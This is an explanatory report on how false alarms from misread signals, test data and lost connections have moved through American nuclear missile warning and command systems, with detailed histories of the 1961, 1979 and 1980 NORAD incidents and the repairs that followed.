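# False alarms and automated retaliation: how a misread network signal or image could set off nuclear or missile launches

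## What a missile warning system does and where a false alarm can enter

A missile warning system uses satellites, radars, computers and communication links to detect missile launches and alert a state's commanders. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning of an attack that is not happening. These systems produce false alarms regularly, and trained crews usually dismiss them within minutes. If nobody dismisses one in time, it could lead to a nuclear launch. Some nuclear missiles can leave their silos two minutes after an order, and they cannot be recalled.

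In a hypothetical case, a computer at a warning centre repeatedly sends a short message down a line to confirm that the line works, as an internet "ping" does. One night a fault alters a few digits, and software at the other end classifies the message as a report of incoming missiles. A second display shows the same missiles because it draws on the same computer, and a retaliatory launch goes ahead before anyone has traced the fault.

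That story is a composite. Nobody is known to have fired a nuclear weapon this way, and as far as the public record shows, no state lets a network signal fire one without a person in between. Even Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was lost, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. But parts of the story have happened. In June 1980, corrupted line-check messages made American screens falsely show Soviet missiles, as Senators Hart and Goldwater reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In 1983, a Soviet system registered sunlight as American missiles, as Messmer recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

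Between a harmless signal and a launch lies a chain of five links:

1. An ambiguous signal appears. Something real but innocent, or an error inside the equipment, resembles the trace of an attack.
2. Software or a person classifies the signal as an attack.
3. The warning travels to people who can act on it, and whatever they check it against agrees with it or fails to contradict it.
4. Someone, or some program, decides to reply.
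5. An irreversible act follows, such as the launch of a missile.

A false alarm causes a launch only if it passes through all five stages. If a president receives the warning and waits, it stops at the decision stage. When an air-defence crew fires on a friendly aircraft, the false alarm has passed through every stage, though the weapon is smaller.

### From sensor to command post

The American warning system is the best documented. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American NC3 system. Hart and Goldwater divided the warning part into sensors, computer centres with their links, and command posts,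 and the division still fits. Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025) that infrared satellites now detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once, and radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts find the missiles in mid-flight. Ground stations pass the satellite data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that judges whether North America is under attack; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would send out a launch order.

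A 2011 Strategic Command instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). A newer instruction may have replaced it, but the three tasks remain, and a false alarm can enter at any of them.

Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. In 1960 a radar in Greenland caught echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack that officers soon recognised as false. Discrimination means working out whether a real launch threatens anyone. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands to train its troops, and the computed danger area for one was unusual enough that American commanders called in senior officers. Notification means passing the result on, and an alarm can arise at this stage even when there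 is nothing in the sky. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but this was an estimate because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

Notification also requires checking the lines between command posts. These lines hardly ever carry news of a threat, so silence could mean either that there is no threat or that a cable is broken. NORAD therefore sent filler messages constantly so that each post could see whether its link was working. The drawback was that these messages used the same circuits as a real attack report. In 1980 they also used the same format, with zeros in place of the number of missiles.

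### Checking one sensor against another

The main defence against sensor errors is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor should agree before commanders believe a warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official wording as "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Warning satellites detect heat, so they can mistake sunlight on a cloud for a rocket engine, but radar detects solid objects and would get no echo. Satellites can also help rule out a false radar warning caused by an echo from the moon, because the moon has no exhaust plume.

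When satellites and radar both detect a missile, one is very probably in flight. They cannot show why someone launched it or what it carries. Knight-Boyle points out that several countries are acquiring missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and no early-warning sensor can tell which kind a missile in flight is carrying.

Making a warning system harder to trigger also makes it more likely to miss a real attack, an error called a false negative. Suppose the software scores each signal for its resemblance to a launch and raises an alarm above some threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer harmless signals set off the alarm, but so do fewer real launches. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between the two errors "a continuing problem". Strategic Command's instruction treats the balance as adjustable but states that "the anomalous report potential can never be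 eliminated". For crews at regional warning units, the instruction uses "false report" for releasing a report of a launch that never happened and "mission failure" for failing to release a report of a real one.

The right threshold depends on what the warning is for. Troops within range of short-range missiles need to take cover at once, so regional commanders have accepted more false reports in return for faster warnings. The instruction requires information that is timely, accurate and "unambiguous" for warning of an attack on North America. Hayes considers "unambiguous" unrealistic because real information is usually degraded, and the instruction's provisions for errors and outages support his view.

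Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000 and misses one real attack in 100. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same hour only once in a million hours (1,000 × 1,000). But the system misses an attack whenever either sensor misses it, which happens in almost two attacks out of 100.

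The figure of a million holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or misleads several supposedly separate safeguards at once. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a fault that affected both, the two would raise a false alarm together about once in 10,000 hours (1/10 × 1/1,000), a hundred times as often as if they were independent.

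In 1980, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. Every other sensor, including the northern radars that would have tracked Soviet intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD. The other three posts saw only what NORAD sent them from those sensors, so all four posts could agree while relying on a single source. Hayes finds a newer version of this problem in the satellites and ground stations that serve both the regional and strategic warning networks, because a fault or cyberattack could mislead both. Older NC3 equipment was partly protected because it wasn't connected to the internet, but Knight-Boyle expects its replacements to be more exposed.

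### Three levels of conference

When data look threatening or just unusual, the command posts confer. In 1980 the United States had three levels of formal conference, and Hart and Goldwater recorded how often each level was used.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluate the sensor data | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats |
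| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the threat and help forces survive it | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Respond to a threat that persists | None, then or earlier |

In eighteen months, 147 possible threats led to four meetings of senior officers and no call to the president. Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, and on this record the crews were good at recognising false alarms, though only in peacetime. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, and whether controllers could have handled a real attack that came just after stray data.

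The conferences have been renamed, but they still bring in progressively more senior people. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities" in which advisers first try to confirm what is happening and then add more senior people. In an apparent surprise mass attack, however, the duty commander would probably bring in the president immediately. A false alarm of that kind would therefore skip the steps that filter out smaller ones.

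### How many minutes there are

A missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. To retaliate before the attack lands, the United States would have to detect and assess it, discuss it, and transmit launch orders within that time.

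Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, drew up a timetable for the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). In it, ground radars confirm the attack 10 to 15 minutes after the launch, the president takes advice and deliberates until about minute 17, and the order goes out between minutes 18 and 20. Knight-Boyle adds that land-based missiles can fire as little as two minutes after they receive the order, and submarines after about 15. By these figures, the silo missiles would leave at around minute 20 to 22, eight or ten minutes before the first warheads arrive. The submarine missiles would leave after those warheads had landed, so the reason to hurry is to launch the silo missiles before they can be hit.

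In an attack from a nearby submarine, missiles would arrive after 15 minutes, so an order at minute 18 would come too late. The president would have to decide sooner and with less evidence.

Estimates of how much of the warning time the president would have to decide agree fairly well. The Congressional Research Service cites outside analysts who put it at under ten minutes. The National Security Archive quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defence, that put it at three to seven minutes in 1979. Some other systems have to respond within seconds, such as an air-defence battery facing an incoming rocket or a program that blocks a suspected cyberattack. Nuclear decisions today leave time for at least a telephone call. In June 1980, when screens at the bomber command showed missiles, officers there called NORAD and learned that it had no sign of them.

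### Firing on warning, firing under attack, or waiting

Whether those minutes matter depends on when a state plans to retaliate. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack, in the strict sense, means firing the surviving missiles after the first warheads have exploded but while the attack continues. Riding out an attack means waiting until it is over and then retaliating with the weapons that are left.

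American usage blurs the terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack". An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, uses "launch-under-attack" for an option that becomes available when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence", which is the same as launch on warning. The Congressional Research Service likewise uses the phrase for plans to fire before most of the attacking warheads had exploded.

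A state that waits for explosions before retaliating will discover a false alarm within half an hour, when no missiles land, unless its detonation sensors have failed too. Launch on warning removes this check because the state fires before the missiles would have landed. Blair dated the change in American practice to the late 1970s, when an option to launch under attack was added to the war plans. He thought the change weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

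Critics of prompt launch argue that having the option creates pressure to use it. Silos are fixed targets, so a president who believes a warning must launch the missiles in them or expect to lose them. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and Tom Collina wrote that American policy is "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack", a judgement Knight-Boyle endorses. Defenders, whose case the Council on Foreign Relations sets out, reply that nothing requires the president to order a launch and that the United States has forces that would survive an attack. Bombers can take off early and turn back, and submarines at sea are hard to destroy. Defenders also doubt that any president would mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and argue that being able to choose between a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence.

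Much of this disagreement is about how a president would weigh the loss of the silos against the chance that the warning is false. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, says in a study that a president can always decline to strike and keep gathering information, but that in some circumstances holding back "may leave the United States in a graver situation". It also accepts that a short time window might increase the risk of miscalculation. The defenders are right that a president is free to wait, but the value of that freedom in a false alarm depends on whether a president would use it with an apparent attack minutes away. No president has yet had to make that decision in a missile attack conference or its successors.

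### People who must approve and people who can only veto

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire without a person's positive action. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service also cites a policy statement in the defence act for 2025 that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions.

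How much protection this gives depends on what the person can check. Launch officers compare codes before they turn their keys to confirm that the order is genuine, but an order that a president gives because of a false warning passes that check. It also satisfies the "always/never" requirement that Cortino and Murphy describe, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders it and never without that order or by accident. Nor would a refusal by some crews necessarily prevent a launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so three crews could refuse without effect. The people who judge the warning therefore have to catch the error before the president gives the order.

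Present warning systems are semi-automated and still need operators to interpret the data, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Operators may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Messmer also describes operators who are willing to challenge a machine but lack the time or information to do so. Tension can make both problems worse. Strategic Command's instruction required operators at regional warning units to take two separate actions before sending a missile report, to guard against sending one by accident. In a crisis or a war, the site commander could reduce that to one action.

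A person who can only veto a launch has less control over it than one who must approve it. With only a veto, the machine proceeds unless someone stops it in time, so an operator who hesitates or trusts the display has in effect agreed. If the officer's connection fails, a launch that needs approval does not happen, but one that only a veto can stop goes ahead. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework yet binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

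## NORAD, 1979 and 1980: test data and line-check messages shown as Soviet attacks

In November 1979, simulated attack data appeared on the live screens of NORAD's warning network. In June 1980, a faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros in NORAD's line-check messages with 2s, an error similar to the one involving the ping in the hypothetical case. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the headquarters of the American bomber force, saw what looked like a Soviet attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers dismissed both the 1979 and 1980 alarms before anyone called President Carter.

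### How zeros became missiles

The fault was in a multiplexer, a small computer that took the results of NORAD's sensor data analysis, formatted them as messages and sent them to the other command posts. When there was nothing to report, it should have sent a string of zeros. The table shows the fault's effect in a simplified layout, using the numbers SAC saw on 3 June.

| Part of the message | Line check as intended | Line check as SAC received it |
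|---|---|---|
| Submarine-launched missiles | 000 | 002, then 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 0000 | 2020 |

Hart and Goldwater found that the 2s appeared at random places in the messages and at random command posts. In binary code 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. Line checks and attack reports had the same format, so the displays at the command posts showed the altered digits as missiles.

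### 3 June by the clock

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, the display at SAC's command post in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first false display, SAC's duty controller had ordered the alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that SAC took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack proved real.

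The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. At about 2:32 the screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, listed as detections by the northern warning radars. Six minutes later the screens at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which had shown no attack until then, began to display 200 missiles. The center's duty officer called a missile display conference, the lowest of the three conference levels. Shortly afterwards the Pentagon screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

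By this time, according to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all four command posts were convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon duty officer still raised the conference to the next level, a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggered precautions. The crew of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, an aircraft from which officers could direct forces if their headquarters were destroyed, prepared to leave. Because they were responding to the level of the conference, they took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. According to the National Security Archive, the aircraft stayed up for several hours.

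Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated a fact sheet describing a similar sequence at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. The aircraft reserved for the president in a nuclear war taxied into position for take-off, but by then the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, and the watch officer told the crew to hold. People also made at least one error. *3/6 June False Indications*, NORAD's chronology by Budura (1980), notes that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles while officers were still sorting out the alarm.

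The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. A Soviet intercontinental missile would also have taken about half an hour to arrive.

### The six-second precursor and the repeat

The same multiplexer had already failed once. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed a different number. Nobody took any alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation, which had not found the fault by 3 June. After that night's false alarm, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the Pentagon did not yet know what had triggered the display. He added that the incident had disturbed defence officials enough that William Perry, then an under secretary of defence, would lead a review of the whole system.

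NORAD's engineers installed a program to recognise the error if it recurred. They then ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault reappeared at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's displays showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Maryland post's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed only a handful.

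SAC crews ran to their aircraft and started engines again, because SAC's instructions had not changed. Other parts of the response were more restrained. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference stayed at the lowest level. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's aircraft did not move. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes, about half as long as on 3 June. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, which left its staff without some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

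The investigators blamed a single chip, which the press priced at 46 cents. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and concluded that the tarnish had not contributed. According to the National Security Archive, a task force considered the chip the most likely cause but was not completely sure. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement.

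### Three clues, and what NORAD could not see

Hart and Goldwater list three observations that led officers to reject the data within minutes.

Most importantly, no sensor had detected a missile. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars, and it appeared on the same boards as NORAD's processed output, so an officer could see 200 missiles in one place and nothing from the sensors in another. SAC had no direct line to the northern radars that had supposedly found 2,020 intercontinental missiles, but the satellites would have detected the heat of those launches several minutes before the radars found anything.

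The displays also did not match any pattern an attack would produce. Missiles appeared and disappeared, their numbers jumped, and the Pentagon's screen showed hundreds of impacts although nothing had exploded.

Finally, the command posts' screens showed different numbers of missiles. NORAD was supposed to send every post the same information, so if one screen showed 2,020 missiles while another showed none, something was wrong with the transmission.

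Officers had the last two clues only because the fault was random. If the circuit had put the same plausible number into every message, the posts would have agreed and the attack would have looked more coherent, leaving officers to rely on the sensors alone.

NORAD staff never saw the false missiles on their own warning screen, because the data shown there bypassed the multiplexer. They also had no display of what NORAD was sending to the other posts. When SAC telephoned on 3 June, NORAD could correctly report that it had no sign of a launch, but its staff could not see that their own equipment was sending the false warnings. The separate route let NORAD judge the sensor data without a false display in front of it, but also made the source of the error harder to find.

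Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers decided the data were false. They asked whether checklists could cover such unusual events and whether controllers had the training to know when to rely on judgement instead. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

### Simulated missiles on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive.

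The 1979 false alarm was much harder to recognize than the one in June 1980, because a test scenario is designed to resemble an attack and random 2s are not. The same information appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, so agreement between the posts did not confirm an attack. Officers could still check the sensors.

William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, forwarded Brown's account of the incident to Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to the account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the sensors did not support the warning. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

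In those six minutes, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defence secretary aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's version is more likely to be right. He had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in a top secret memorandum within two weeks of the alarm, and a false statement about the movements of bomber crews would have been easy to expose.

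Carter wrote on the memorandum that the episode was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to the source notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, complained that it was impossible to tell from Brown's explanation what had happened.

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was using a simulation to test its new computer system, 427M, when the data moved "inexplicably" into the live display. The Archive therefore considers the usual story, that someone loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of testing that the exact failure could not be reproduced. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

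Before the accident, NORAD's staff had recognised the danger of running tests on the live system and had asked for a separate computer. They told Senator Hart that the request was turned down for "lack of funds".

### The Soviet reaction

On 14 November Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a secret message about the incident, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that America's top leaders had not known about the warning at the time. Three weeks later a mid-level diplomat delivered the American reply, which called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Soviet diplomats answered that their concern had been genuine and they had not wanted a polemic.

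Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, found the American reply insulting. He asked in a State Department (1979) memorandum whether Washington would not also worry if it learned that a similar Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. He added that such alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him.

Starting bomber engines and launching a command aircraft are sensible precautions if a warning may be real, but to Soviet observers they could look like preparations for an attack. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see signs of an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. The Soviet foreign minister and the Soviet ambassador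 in Washington both asked about the June alerts.

### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. In his 1996 memoir, Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and identify the targets. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

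In its 2012 collection, the National Security Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979. WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* reports that Brzezinski himself dated it to 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview. But Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, date it to 3 June 1980.

Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November, but other details fit June better. The June alarm began at 2:26 in the morning, and the figure of 2,200 consists only of 2s and 0s, like those the faulty multiplexer tended to produce. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the Pentagon's conference call on the night of the June alarm and found it "eerie".

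Details from a third alarm may have entered the story. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to say that a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. A radar had picked up a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's recollection years later, and details from separate nights could easily have become mixed. June 1980 seems the more likely date for the call Gates described, but the evidence is inconclusive.

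### The repairs

After the 1979 alarm, NORAD barred staff from connecting the test computer to the live system without advance coordination. The June 1980 alarms led to many more changes. Hart and Goldwater describe them, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviews them. The table matches the main changes to the steps from a harmless signal to a launch.

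| Repair | What it prevents | Link protected |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test facility in Colorado Springs | Simulated attacks reaching the live computers | Ambiguous signal |
| Error-checking codes on messages | Displays accepting digits altered in transmission | Ambiguous signal |
| New line-check format with no missile numbers | A damaged check passing for an attack report | Classification as an attack |
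| Programs that trace each outgoing message | NORAD sending a warning that its own data do not support | Spread of the warning |
| Display of outgoing messages at NORAD | NORAD sending a false warning without noticing | Spread of the warning |
| Open telephone line between command posts | Posts acting separately on conflicting screens | Spread of the warning |
| Comparison with direct sensor data at SAC | Bomber crews responding to NORAD's output alone | Decision to reply |

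The new message format was the simplest change and the most direct fix for the misread line check. The line-check message now reported only the state of the communications system, so a wrong digit could no longer appear as incoming missiles. An alarm also sounded in NORAD's command post if its equipment sent a message containing missile numbers. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

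The error-checking codes and the tracing programs catch different faults. In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender computes a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed on the way. But if a circuit alters the message before the sender computes the number, the check will pass. The tracing programs detect this kind of error by following a message through its whole preparation and comparing what leaves NORAD with what went in.

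Under SAC's old rule, the duty officer sent crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack. The new rule, as Budura summarises it, was to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors reported directly. This added a check against false displays, but bombers would have less time to escape if an attack were real. The full procedures are still secret. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), declassified in January 2025, describes a conference call held to make sure every command understood them, but censors removed the passage that sets them out.

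The separate test facility cost $16 million. GAO concluded that it should prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm, and that the new formats and checks should prevent a repeat of the one in June 1980. GAO attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, not just to a bad chip. Some chips will fail, but a better-designed system would have stopped the altered message.

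Senators Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as payroll machines, which they said guaranteed delay and obsolescence. But GAO's auditors found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused either the false alarms or the 427M system's years of delay. They blamed the delay on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time work. NORAD had objected to that order for one part of the system.

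### How close was war?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They said people had recognised the machines' false information and prevented any irrevocable step. Sending crews to the bombers was a precaution, and senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before an aircraft left on a nuclear mission. Brown also told Carter that the United States would not take offensive action on false information, but in the same memorandum he called the situation "very serious" and said his confidence in the computers had weakened further. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis" but did not explain how.

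According to the National Security Archive's summary of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan saw the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in such a complex system, and as symptoms of deeper flaws in the command system's design. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, which let them keep believing that the system was foolproof. Sagan also argued that if the same false data had appeared during a serious confrontation with Moscow, or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

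A Soviet missile test could have coincided with a false alarm, though this was unlikely. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If the tests were spread evenly, the chance of one falling within a 33-minute alarm like that of 3 June would be roughly 1 in 300. A single test would not have looked like 200 missiles, but the sensors would have detected a launch, and officers relied most on the absence of detections to recognize a false alarm. A coincidence would be more likely in a crisis if the other side were exercising its forces more often.

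The record supports part of Sagan's criticism of how officials learned from the alarms. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer and the failure of the program installed after 3 June both fit it. But NORAD did learn something between the two episodes. It launched ten fighters in November and none in June, and the 1980 repairs went well beyond replacing a chip.

The senators were right about the two alarms they investigated, since no commander with authority over nuclear weapons appears to have believed either warning. Their finding is weaker evidence about the next false alarm, which might be more convincing or come at a more dangerous time. Blair's objection that prompt launch weakens the need to confirm an attack first also still applied, because the repairs did not change the war plans.

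Within days of the June alarms, Odom, a White House official, urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, arguing that the military could not be left to review the problem alone. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and a chain of command that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

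Five years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that NORAD had addressed the known faults but that false events had not stopped. NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at other commands, so two posts might disagree when nothing had failed. This made disagreement between posts, one of the clues in June 1980, a less reliable sign of a false alarm. Blair also wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980, but that the failures had not triggered alert measures. If he was right, officers were stopping false signals before any crew started an engine.

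## Lost or jammed connections taken for an attack: 1961, 1967, 1968 and 2010

In June 1980, messages that should have reported no missiles appeared to report some. A false alarm can also begin when messages stop arriving. If officers lose contact with a radar station in Greenland, they cannot tell from the silence whether a cable has broken or a warhead has destroyed the station. Lost or jammed connections led SAC to ready extra bombers in 1961 and 1967. A bomber crash in 1968 could have cut off a radar station in a way that closely resembled a nuclear strike. In 2010, launch crews lost contact with 50 missiles, but nobody raised an attack warning.

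### Why silence counts as evidence

A missing reply is usually evidence of an attack, because replies are more likely to go missing during an attack than on an ordinary day. An attacker has good reason to blind the warning system first. In May 1961, American radicals dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States. The damage interrupted SAC's alert network and briefly raised fears that Soviet agents were preparing the way for an attack. Chiles (2014) notes in *DEFCON Diaries* that most analysts at the time expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage.

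If commanders ignored lost connections, an enemy could cut the lines and then attack without warning. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) applies this reasoning to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the radar stations that watched the northern approaches to the United States. An enemy could deceive, black out or destroy the radars, but would risk losing surprise because such events "could be treated as potential indicators of attack".

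The drawback is that the lines set off a false alarm whenever they fail by themselves. How seriously to take a silence therefore depends on how often that happens and how often real attacks occur (the base rate). Officers who believe their lines cannot all fail together will find a complete silence very alarming.

### November 1961: four minutes without the radars

*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), by a Washington newspaper reporter, gives the fullest early account of the 1961 alarm. At five in the morning, at the height of the Berlin crisis, lights on a board in SAC's underground headquarters in Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with the two BMEWS stations. The officers knew that an enemy might destroy the stations as the first step in a massive attack. They informed SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but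 those lines were dead too.

Neither explanation seemed likely to them. American intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for a strike, but SAC had duplicate and even triplicate circuits, which in theory made it impossible to lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same time. Missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so Power did not wait for an explanation. He used a red telephone connected to every SAC base to order all bombers on alert to taxi to the runways and prepare to take off.

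Contact returned after just over four minutes. The radars were unharmed, and nobody had attacked Colorado Springs. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Half of its bomber force was waiting to take off twelve and a half minutes after Power's order. If Power had waited four minutes for the lines to recover, the bombers would have been ready after sixteen and a half minutes, which might have been too late in a real attack.

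Lost contact made headquarters more alert, but even if Power had sent the bombers into the air, their orders were to turn back unless they received a further order to proceed. By contrast, Perimeter, the later Soviet retaliation system, used lost contact as one of the conditions for a launch.

According to Fryklund, leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending the bombers a final order. Pentagon officials had a motive to stress this, because they wanted to convince the public that an error could not start a war. In a classified history, Wainstein and colleagues confirm that SAC could launch bombers on an ambiguous warning and recall them.

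The Pentagon kept the alarm secret for four months, partly to find and correct the fault first. It then blamed a design mistake, saying that the backup lines all ran together at one point and the trouble occurred there. Engineers had since separated the lines, but officials refused to give the exact cause.

Later accounts disagree about the details. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, in a list of close calls that follows Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* where sources conflict, dates the alarm to 24 November and attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Chiles gives the same date but attributes the alarm to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* cites an AT&T switch. The shared point of failure is well established because the Pentagon admitted it in 1962, but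 what went wrong there remains uncertain.

Some later accounts add that the crew of a B-52 bomber flying near Thule, Greenland, radioed the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. Fryklund does not mention the aircraft. It may well have helped, but the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung overstates its role by crediting it alone with averting a response, because the lines came back within minutes and Power had ordered only a precaution.

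The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation mistakenly lists Fylingdales, in England, as a third lost radar station. The Air Force's official history of the radars, Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, shows that Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963.

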